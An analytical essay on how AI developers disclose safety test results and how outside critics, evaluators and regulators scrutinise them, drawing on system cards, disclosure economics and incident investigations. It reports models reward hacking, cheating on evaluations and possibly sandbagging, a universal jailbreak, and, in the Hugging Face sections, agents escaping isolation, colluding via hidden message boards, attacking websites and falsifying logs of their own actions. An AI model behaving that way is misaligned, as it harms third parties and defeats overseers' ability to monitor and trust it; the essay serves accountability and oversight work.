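A more cynical explanation is that alarming results advertise a powerful model. This could be partly true, but it explains only some of what Anthropic publishes. Samadi notes that the Claude 4 card also covers reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to get credit for a task without doing what its developer wanted. Reports of cheating are unlikely to make a coding model more attractive to buyers. The researchers who write these documents may also want to warn people, whatever the company's lawyers or marketing staff want.

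The Claude card therefore shows that developers sometimes publish bad news about their own models, but not that they would publish a result that could stop a profitable release.

### Was Claude Mythos as dangerous as Anthropic said?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It considered the model so good at hacking that it started Project Glasswing, an initiative worth more than $100 million, to secure important software. The announcement was a warning, but it also flattered Anthropic, and most people couldn't try the model themselves. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes one skeptic who thought the company was "planting seeds in the hype garden." The skeptic didn't doubt some of the results, but wanted to know under what conditions the model had found software flaws and how much humans had helped.

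The AI Security Institute did have access to the model. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a system to find hidden text, and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The institute called the model "a step up" but added that AI hacking was already improving rapidly.

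In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find on Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. Some skeptics had argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and had been released without leading to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguished finding a flaw in a program from turning a known flaw into a working attack, two abilities that the debate had tended to treat as one.

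Epoch confirmed the claim about building attacks. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 and performed at the level that past progress suggested models would reach about seven months later.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Project Glasswing had produced a surge in reported vulnerabilities, but people were also spending much more money looking for them. Suppose a team spends $1 million running an older model and finds 50 flaws, then spends $20 million running a new one and finds 1,000. It has found 20 times as many, but still only 50 per million dollars. To learn whether the new model is better, the team would need to know how many flaws the older one would find with the same $20 million. (It might find fewer than 1,000, since the easiest flaws go first.)

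Other readers also fell between alarm and dismissal. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi thought the model was roughly on trend after allowing for its larger size and the time since earlier models, but that its hacking ability had still become "quite scary." In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin defended an alarmed video he had made about the model, but thought there was about a 50% chance that people had overstated its abilities.

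Epoch's review gave outsiders a better idea of how urgently to prepare for AI-built attacks. It had no visible effect on Anthropic, which had released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, two days before it came out. Anthropic or its partners could settle the question about finding flaws by publishing what they spent and running an older model on the same software with the same budget.

Technical readers can criticize a developer's safety claim in more depth when it publishes its whole argument and test results than when it only states that a model is below a threshold. Google DeepMind published such an argument in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. It concluded that a model lacked the ability to scheme, or secretly work against its developer. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined the argument and raised substantive new concerns in *Lessons from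 External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

### The regular readers

Most journalists move on after the first story, so a few specialists do much of the close reading. Zvi Mowshowitz often reviews a major system card in several long posts. One method in his review of Claude Opus 4.6 is to compare a model's answers on dangerous biology with its answers on related but harmless science. If the model does unexpectedly badly only on the dangerous questions, it may be holding back, and its low score is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

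Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the website AI Lab Watch, mainly examines whether companies' tests support their conclusions, and argued in 2025 that they mostly don't. He also wrote the LessWrong post about xAI's limit on dishonesty. The Midas Project compares companies' promises with what they publish, as it did in its complaints under SB 53.

All of them depend on the developer publishing enough detail. Mowshowitz could check one kind of biology result against another only because Anthropic had reported both. When Google published a short summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro, he could do little more than complain that it was short. A policy tracker also needs a copy of the old policy, which companies sometimes overwrite. Reviewers also need time, and if a long card comes out with the model, customers may use the model for days before anyone reads the card properly.

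As a result, the most open developers can attract the most detailed criticism. A reader who counted critical posts might conclude that Anthropic's models were the most dangerous, when the company had just published more for critics to examine. Scorecards can partly correct for this, because graders can mark a company down for what it hasn't published. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came last.

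### Did the criticism change anything?

Critics have been most successful at getting companies to change their documents. Google expanded a model card that critics had called meager, and later published its reports alongside its models. But the lawmakers had also asked Google to name its outside testers in every release, and it still didn't name them in its report on Gemini 3 Pro three months later.

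Some criticism has had no visible effect. xAI kept offering its coding model after critics pointed out that the model had exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty, and xAI later dropped the limit. OpenAI answered both complaints under SB 53 by saying it was confident it had complied.

None of the Gemini, Claude or Mythos cases clearly shows outside criticism of a document changing how a developer tested, trained or released a model. Google planned its extra hacking tests because of its own results, and Anthropic discovered the blackmail itself. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, provides better evidence. The AI Security Institute spent six hours attacking the model's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a way to bypass them for many kinds of forbidden request. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, OpenAI said it had fixed the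 problem and that outside testers had confirmed the fix.

The institute found the weakness through testing, not by reading a system card. It had access to the safeguards and experts who could attack them. OpenAI might have fixed the problem just as quickly if nobody had published the result, so the fix isn't clear evidence that criticism changed its conduct. The published account was still useful because it let Transformer question whether the repaired safeguards were good enough.

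The shortage of clear cases doesn't prove that critics have no influence. Companies rarely say that they changed a plan because of a blog post, and a change that follows an article may already have been under way. Regulators, customers and employees often want the same things as the critics, so it is hard to tell which group caused a change.

Critics can also affect a decision before they know about it. By Karnofsky's account, Anthropic's staff anticipated critics when they warned that the company would have to explain any change to its safeguards. If that warning stopped a bad change, outsiders would not have known. This is one insider's recollection, but it describes a way documents can make AI safer that a search for public reversals would miss.

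Developers could make this easier to study by publishing a dated list of the main criticisms they receive and what they did about each. The list would be more convincing if an outside reviewer could check it against internal records, for example to see whether staff had planned a change before the criticism arrived.

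## What do the documents leave out?

Critics can work only with what a developer chooses to publish. Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary markets, where sellers usually know more about a product than buyers do. They first concluded that hiding bad news shouldn't work.

### Why silence should give a developer away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined someone selling apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100 each. The seller can't lie about how many apples are in a box, because the buyer can count them afterwards, but he can say as little as he likes. If he says that a box contains at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that it contains exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. He gains nothing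 by being vague, even if he has no competitors. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found the same pattern in a model of a salesman whose customers assume that anything he withholds about his product is unfavorable.

Suppose that 100 AI developers have each measured how dangerous their model is on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst, and that 20 of them are at each level. Every developer wants to look as safe as possible, and it can prove its result or keep quiet, but it can't lie. If nobody published anything, readers would assume that each model was at the average level, 3. The developers at levels 1 and 2 look better than that if they publish, so they do. The average of the remaining levels is 4, so the developers at level 3 publish too. Readers then assume that the silent developers average 4.5, so the developers at level 4 publish. Only the 20 developers at level 5 stay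 silent, and readers can infer their level from their silence.

If AI developers and their readers behaved this way, the motive behind a safety document would hardly matter. A developer that cared only about its reputation would publish every result except the very worst, and readers could infer that one. A law against lying would also leave little need for a law requiring disclosure. Grossman considered only truthful sellers partly because he wanted to know what a disclosure law would add to a ban on fraud.

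### How a bad result can stay hidden

The argument works only if readers know that a silent developer has a result. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter, in *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*, explain his idea that investors can't be sure a manager has any information. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and look the same to investors as a manager with no news.

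Suppose that half of the 100 AI developers never ran a reliable test and can't prove that they didn't. The other 50 have results, ten at each level. If the developers at levels 4 and 5 stay silent, they join the 50 without results, whose models average 3. The silent group's average is then (50 × 3 + 10 × 4 + 10 × 5) / 70, or about 3.4. Publishing still makes a developer at level 3 look better than staying silent would, but it makes one at level 4 look worse. So the developers at levels 4 and 5 don't publish, and their models seem only a little more dangerous than average.

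Readers in this example are right about the silent group as a whole, but they can't tell a developer with a bad result from one that never looked. Hiding a bad result gets harder as fewer developers can plausibly claim not to have looked. If only ten lacked results and the other 90 were spread evenly across the levels, readers would estimate the silent group's average level at about 4.3, and only the developers at level 5 would hide. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter found the same effect when they applied Dye's idea to financial risk. In their model, managers disclose low risks and withhold high ones, and they disclose more when investors think the managers probably know the risk.

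AI developers can often claim not to know how dangerous a model is. Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer that publishes nothing about a danger may have a bad result, a result it can't interpret, or no result.

Grossman also assumed that buyers could easily understand and check what a seller told them, though he recognized that this often isn't true. A doctor who wanted to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers might first have to give his patient four years of medical training. He could instead say that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, but the patient couldn't verify that. A developer's claim that its model couldn't meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon is more like the doctor's claim than a count of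 apples.

### Are readers suspicious enough?

Hiding results works even better when readers are trusting. Suppose all 100 developers have results, but readers assume every silent developer has average risk. The developers at levels 4 and 5 hide, and those at level 3 look the same whether they publish or not. If level 3 publishes, the 40 silent developers have an average risk of 4.5, but readers assume it is 3, so they underestimate the risk of the group as well as of each developer in it.

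In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested how people behave in a simple game where senders had private information and receivers had to act without it if the sender kept quiet. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, as the theory predicts. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

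The players in a game like this aren't safety researchers, and someone who reviews every major system card is probably harder to fool. But the finding about feedback is discouraging, because players can learn after each round what a silent sender was hiding, while people who read a system card rarely find out what the developer left out. These readers get few chances to learn how suspicious to be, and customers and legislators get even fewer because they read fewer cards.

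### Where the gaps are

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measure of what AI developers disclose. It scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for how much they had said about building their main model, its properties, and its use after release. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36.

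The scores of 58 and 41 aren't directly comparable because Wan and colleagues changed many of the questions, added companies, and collected the information themselves for six companies. In 2024, every company had submitted its own report. Mistral, one of the six, fell 37 points, and some of that may only reflect its not submitting a report. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Meta and OpenAI among the companies that did submit reports, so a missing report can't explain their falls of 29 and 14 points. Amazon, Anthropic and Google fell by six points or fewer, which could easily be an effect of the new questions.

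Some companies clearly became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model. It didn't disclose this in 2025, but it was still one of the three highest scorers.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and the models' effects on the economy. Some of these subjects have little to do with catastrophic danger, so a company could get a low score and still tell readers most of what they need to know about its model's biological weapons risk. Missing usage data matters more because, even if a developer describes its filters in detail, outsiders can't tell how often people try to misuse the model or how often they succeed.

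No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate the model. This could lead readers to misjudge the model's risk. A model trained on the answers to a biology test will look more dangerous than it is, and one trained on a test of honesty or good behavior may look safer than it is.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them. The index assessed xAI on Grok 3, and the xAI cards with dishonesty rates came with later models, so xAI has since disclosed some of what was missing. All the models in the index predate SB 53's reporting duties, so the scores are a baseline for judging the law and don't show what developers disclose under it.

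### Results without reasons

Developers can publish many test results without explaining why those results show that a model is safe. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, found this gap at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which implied that they couldn't yet do so. But it reported that its o3 model did well on the first of four biology tests and matched or beat experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why these scores put the model below its danger threshold, or what scores would have put it above.

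Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 didn't need the stricter safeguards it had applied to Claude Opus 4, but mostly didn't say which of its many biology tests it had based that conclusion on. For one set of three simulated networks that models try to hack, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 had "generally higher performance" than an earlier model, which had already passed two of the three.

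Stein-Perlman also noticed an omission that a reader of the Claude 4 card alone would have missed. For a previous model, Anthropic had written that scores on one biology test were so high that the test could no longer rule out danger. For Claude 4, Anthropic reported that the models were below the threshold on that test and didn't mention its earlier doubts.

Another common omission concerns elicitation, getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. A model may fail because it lacks an ability, or because the testers gave it the wrong tools or too few attempts. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5 percent to 100 percent. Meta's tests hadn't shown that its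 model was safe, though Stein-Perlman doesn't think it was dangerous.

He admits he cherry-picked these examples, because developers published too little for a systematic analysis. He also credits Google DeepMind with scores on hacking tests that were low enough to suggest safety, though the company hadn't said what score would have worried it.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more systematically. They used STREAM, a checklist they had helped write for reporting chemical and biological tests. For most of the tests, two people separately judged whether the developer had given each piece of information on the checklist, and all three researchers settled any disagreements. They then invited each company to object.

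At least one developer fully supplied eight of the 23 items and at least partly supplied another eight. No developer supplied the remaining seven, which included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and a concrete statement of the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available, so the typical report at the time was probably worse.

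Some of the missing information would have changed how readers understood a result. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests only with those of its earlier models, which showed that the new model was better but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts from other studies. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one test the experts had taken a harder version, so the comparison flatters the model.)

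Their example from o3 is more innocent. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59 percent on a virology test, the same as its earlier model o1, in a format where the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder format where the model must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI had told readers which format it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation. Even so, readers of OpenAI's report would have missed a real improvement in a dangerous ability.

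Readers also need to know who did the testing. *Audit Cards* (2025), a study of evaluation reports more generally, found that most omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and how much access they had to the model. Without those details, "an outside organization tested the model" could describe a month of work by biologists or an afternoon with the public chatbot.

### More than 80 lost agents

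A lawsuit or an investigation can reveal something that a developer's reports left out. One possible example is California Attorney General Bonta's allegation that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

Accounts of California's complaint against OpenAI already differ in how they count and describe the incidents. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) notes that the complaint has "over 80" where Bonta's press release has "at least 80." Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, gives the number as 81 in the headline and calls the incidents undisclosed. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, describes them as escapes from containment.

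The passage in Bonta's complaint doesn't support all of this. It refers to losses of control, which could include an agent that ignored an instruction without leaving its test environment. It also doesn't describe all the incidents as secret. OpenAI had already written publicly about the Hugging Face break-in, and Bonta refers to several other attacks that OpenAI or outsiders had identified since July. Their targets included code databases, public information websites, and foreign government databases of health information. Some of the 80 incidents may well have been public before he sued.

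The total is hard to interpret without the details that Bonta says OpenAI refused to provide. Eighty losses of control in 1,000 tests would be alarming, while 80 in ten million might mean that OpenAI counts very minor events. Outsiders would need to know how OpenAI defines a loss of control, how many tests it ran, and how serious each incident was. They would also want to know how many incidents OpenAI noticed itself, since it learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim.

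This number is missing partly because no standard document has an obvious place for it. Developers publish system cards for models they are releasing, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental versions. An incident with a model that is never released may not belong in any card. The incident reports that SB 53 requires don't fill this gap, because they are confidential and cover only some losses of control.

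Before Bonta's investigation, outsiders could reasonably have wondered whether OpenAI had a total. If his account is accurate, it does. Readers can no longer suppose that OpenAI never counted, so they have more reason to assume the worst if it doesn't explain the figure. They can still suppose that its competitors never counted, because nobody outside those companies knows whether they keep a similar total.

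### Good reasons to keep quiet

Developers sometimes withhold information for the public's benefit. A sample question from a test about biological weapons could teach someone a useful step toward making one. Details of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help attackers do the same. Publishing a whole test can also ruin it, because later models may be trained on the questions and appear to have abilities when they have only memorized the answers.

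Commercial secrecy is harder to defend as a public benefit. A company may reasonably want to keep good elicitation methods from competitors. But because those methods may also help attackers, a developer can cite safety as its reason for omitting them when its main concern is money. Readers who see only the omission can't tell which reason led to it.

Reed and colleagues suggest ways to keep a secret without asking readers to trust the developer completely. A developer can publish one sample question with the name of the pathogen blacked out. It can also show its elicitation methods to an independent organization, which then states publicly that the testers followed good practice. Reed and colleagues counted an omitted item as present if the developer said it was left out because it was sensitive and an outsider confirmed the missing details. Mills reports that OpenAI announced, on the day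 California sued, that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. These evaluators could vouch for withheld details if the company lets them say what they find.

None of these reasons covers most of the gaps that Reed and colleagues or Stein-Perlman describe. Human scores for the virology test were available in a published paper. Disclosing an evaluator's conflicts of interest, or which tests decided the verdict, wouldn't help anybody make a weapon. A developer might prefer not to name the exact score that would change its mind, because it weighs many kinds of evidence together and the science is unsettled. Reed and colleagues accept that reason for avoiding fixed rules, but they still want developers to publish in advance an example of evidence they would find worrying, which they could revise later.

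The conclusion of a test is usually safe to publish even when the details are hazardous. A developer can announce that a model has reached a dangerous level without explaining how to misuse it, as OpenAI did with Astra. A developer that withholds the level as well as the details therefore needs another reason.

### Does partial disclosure still help?

Defenders can point out that the critics did nearly all of this work with material the developers had published. Stein-Perlman could question OpenAI's conclusion about o3 only because OpenAI had reported that the model matched or beat experts. Reed and colleagues could compare Gemini with human experts because Google had published Gemini's scores. Both sets of results made the developer's own reassurance look weaker, and a company that was simply hiding bad news would have left them out.

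Partial disclosure can be worse than silence for a trusting reader. Suppose a model gets risk scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in five areas, and its developer publishes only the two lowest. A reader who averages the published scores will assume a risk of 1.5, but with no scores at all might have guessed about 3, the correct average. A suspicious reader would ask about the other three areas, but only if they knew those areas existed.

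In a standard template, a blank next to "human expert score" is much easier to spot than a missing sentence in a system card of more than 100 pages, and a journalist can ask about it without understanding virology. Templates can also prompt companies to disclose more. When the transparency index began asking companies to complete a standard report in 2024, they made new information public on an average of 16.6 of its 100 indicators. Some of these disclosures were easy, such as confirming that they hadn't used human labor to create training data, but several companies also revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used.

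Meta's and OpenAI's lower scores suggest that some companies didn't keep up their effort. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five landed in the middle of the 2025 ranking. They suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little benefit in a very good one. A template can push such a company to fill in only the easiest boxes. Reed and colleagues nonetheless had the impression that developers' reports were becoming more detailed, and Google's 90-page report on Gemini 4 is a later example.

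The most useful box on a template might be one marked "not tested." In the example where half the developers had no results, those at levels 4 and 5 could stay silent and be mistaken for untested developers, who had no way to identify themselves. If the untested developers could tick a box, and the law punished false ticks, they would no longer be silent. Developers at level 4 would then publish to avoid being mistaken for those at level 5, and readers could again infer the worst result from silence.

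However, a developer could avoid a bad result by never running the test. If readers treat untested models as average, a developer that ticks the box to say it didn't run the test gets a reading of 3. If it runs the test and the result is certain to become public, its reading is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, which also averages 3. The test costs money and on average doesn't improve the developer's reputation, and a developer that already suspects a bad result would be better off not running it. A template therefore needs to come with a duty to run the most important tests, whereas SB 53 lets developers choose whether to run them.

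## Are the readers independent enough to judge?

A developer could complete a perfect template and still escape criticism if nobody who understood the answers was free to object. Readers can be captured without anyone being dishonest. An evaluator may depend on the developer for income or early access to its models. A reader with no such ties may have far too much to read. An expert who reads everything may judge the model only by the developer's criteria, without asking whether those criteria are any good. A customer or legislator may take a company's safety team and auditor as proof that its models are safe.

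These problems need different remedies, because public funding for evaluators won't shorten a 200-page document, and shortening it won't help a reader who never questions the threshold.

### How an expected reader changes the writing

Readers can affect a safety document before they see it, because its writers know they will have to explain themselves. Psychologists have studied this effect by telling people they will have to justify a judgment, and varying the audience and when people are told. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed these experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People are most self-critical when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants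 accuracy, and cares about how people reached their judgments.

In one 1989 experiment, Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people for their views on political issues. People who expected to explain themselves to a stranger of unknown politics considered more sides of each issue. Those who knew the listener's politics shifted their stated views toward the listener's. People who had committed to a view before learning they would have to explain it mostly produced arguments in its defense.

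Companies usually finish a system card shortly before launch, when they have built the model and probably set a date. The card's authors also know roughly what their readers want, since customers look for reassurance and regulators look for compliance. The experiments suggest that authors in this position will tend to write what readers want to see and find reasons to justify the launch. Stein-Perlman found a gap between companies' test results and their conclusions, which fits that pattern, though haste or secrecy could also explain it.

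The comparison is limited because the experiments mostly tested individuals making judgments with little at stake, while teams of engineers and lawyers write system cards. The company also runs many of its tests well before launch, and a team that expects a hostile expert to examine its methods may test more carefully. This effect should be strongest if the team writes down in advance which results would change the company's plans, and if it can't predict what the reviewer will think of the results.

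### Who lets the evaluators in?

An outside evaluator can usually test an unreleased model only if the developer allows it. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it access to the final model, to a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual restrictions, and to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk and told METR about incidents inside the company. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing its post.

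OpenAI reviewed METR's evaluation on the informal understanding that it would check only for confidential material, and METR didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight."

Both sides had good reasons to accept these terms. A developer is unlikely to show its model's raw reasoning to someone who can publish all of it, and METR thinks developers sharing technical details in confidence is valuable. METR also remained free to publish anything that relied only on public information. But special access matters most when it reveals something the public doesn't know, and the developer can block those findings.

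METR made a similar bargain with four companies at once. It tested internal models at OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, and saw non-public evidence about how well each company controls its AI agents, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR would use in public. An evaluator that works with four developers loses less if one stops cooperating, but the other three will notice if it embarrasses one.

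None of the companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues graded had promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings freely. The freedom METR describes depends on its relationship with OpenAI, and a less established evaluator might not get it.

### What happened when outsiders investigated OpenAI?

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is good evidence that terms like these don't have to produce a bland report, though they easily could. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents had also learned to falsify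 parts of the record of their own actions.

A company would be unlikely to advertise those findings, and the researchers had enough access to support them. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' raw reasoning, and roughly 1.2 million entries from where the agents left messages. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

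The outside researchers couldn't run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data, so it was important to check whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it supplied nearly 1,200, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The researchers then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Other evaluators could copy this method, but it works only if the collection of messages is nearly complete.

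OpenAI had much more influence over the questions. It set the dates covered, June 26 to July 13, although agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI requested about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behavior. That question was fair, even though a company under criticism would naturally welcome it, because an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the test's targets were impossible to break into by the permitted method.

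Wijk and colleagues agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, or the company's plans to prevent another incident. They also didn't investigate whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern. A regulator would want to know all of this, and California's lawsuit is largely about the safeguards.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The researchers state at the top that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, so readers can tell roughly where the gaps are, which is rarely possible with a system card. The researchers also edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

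Several readers on LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* appeared, thought this fell well short of independence. One argued that the evaluators' access to future incidents depends entirely on OpenAI's goodwill, and wanted them to have powers closer to those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the researchers back when their data proved inadequate. Both points are fair. OpenAI's control seems to have limited which questions the researchers could ask much more than how they could answer them, but a company can protect itself quite well by choosing the questions.

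METR has since pressed for a more regular arrangement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically. It also wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government, so it doesn't need developers' money. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during one of its own tests. The institute had run the test with internet access and without the model's cybersecurity safeguards, so the finding was embarrassing for both the institute and Anthropic. In December, it reported that two OpenAI models, again without safeguards, had taken over its hardest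 simulated company network. This was alarming, but it supported the Critical rating OpenAI had already given the models. The institute still needs developers to hand over their models in time, which Google didn't do with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Does it help to admit a conflict of interest?

METR dealt with its dependence on OpenAI partly by disclosing it to readers. Doctors and financial advisers often disclose conflicts of interest too, but disclosure can backfire, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar they could see only briefly and from a distance. Each person got advice from someone who had examined the jar up close. The guessers earned more for accurate guesses, but some advisers earned more when the guesses were high.

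When these advisers kept their conflict secret, they suggested about $20 on average, and the guessers said about $17. When the advisers disclosed the conflict, they suggested about $24, and the guessers said about $18. The guessers discounted the advice more once they knew about the conflict, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. They earned less than when they didn't know about it, while the advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned people, or may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say.

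METR's warning was more helpful than the warnings in the coin-game experiment, because METR told readers what not to rely on its evaluation for. A sentence in a system card disclosing that the developer paid its outside testers and set their task would be closer to the experiment's warnings. Readers would know to trust the testers' verdict less, but not by how much.

Disclosure may work better when advisers can avoid the conflict. In a 2014 study, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who had to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it, apparently so that they could report having none. METR refuses payment, so it can report something similar. But it still depends on developers for access, because only OpenAI can supply an unreleased OpenAI model.

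### Too much to read

A developer can also overwhelm independent readers with information. Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, described a version of this problem in American regulation in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). An agency writing a rule must consider the evidence and comments it receives, and a court may strike down the rule if the agency ignores an important objection. The law puts almost no limit on how much people can submit. Companies with large budgets therefore submit enormous technical files, and groups with less money struggle to keep up or drop out. Wagner calls this "information capture."

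Companies can overwhelm an agency with comments without intending to. A company that leaves an objection out of its comments may be unable to raise it in court later, so its lawyers include everything. An AI developer's lawyers may likewise fill a long safety document with warnings so that they can point to one if an accident happens.

System cards have become long enough for this to matter. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had about 120 pages in May 2025, and its card for Claude Opus 4.6 had more than 200 the following February. Google's reports have grown even faster. At two minutes a page, a 200-page card takes almost seven hours to read without checking any claims, which is more time than most journalists covering a launch have.

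A long system card is still better than the "meager" one that Google first published for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because a specialist with a few days to spare can do much more with 200 pages. Nobody has to read a system card in full, whereas Wagner's agencies can't safely ignore their mail. But extra detail can mislead people as well as tire them. Lerner and Tetlock describe experiments in which people who expected to justify a judgment gave more weight to irrelevant details, perhaps because they wanted to be thorough.

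In *Incomprehensible!* (2019), Wagner and Will Walker argued that the law should make authors responsible for being understood, since they usually know which facts matter. For a system card, that could mean a short opening section naming the few tests that decided the verdict, the result that came closest to changing it, and the pages with the evidence. A critic could then start with the weakest point instead of searching for it.

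Readers increasingly use AI models to do the reading, which makes them dependent in a different way. The Hugging Face transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarize them. Its agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, including errors that the researchers didn't catch for some time. The model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. About 5 percent of the attackers had been copies of the same model. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. An evaluator could at least compare its answers with those of a model from another company.

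### Judging by the developer's own standard

In 2025, OpenAI asked METR to review its tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it planned to publish. OpenAI wanted to know whether someone could retrain the model to reach the High level in its Preparedness Framework. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations within limits that OpenAI had set. Each had to improve or add to the testing, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. These limits were practical for a company preparing a release, but they ruled out any improvement that would have taken two months. The review also couldn't show whether High was a sensible threshold.

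An evaluator can use its own tests instead, but it may still need the developer's help to interpret the results. METR usually measures a model's "time horizon," the length of task, in human working hours, that the model can complete 50% of the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if it excluded those attempts.

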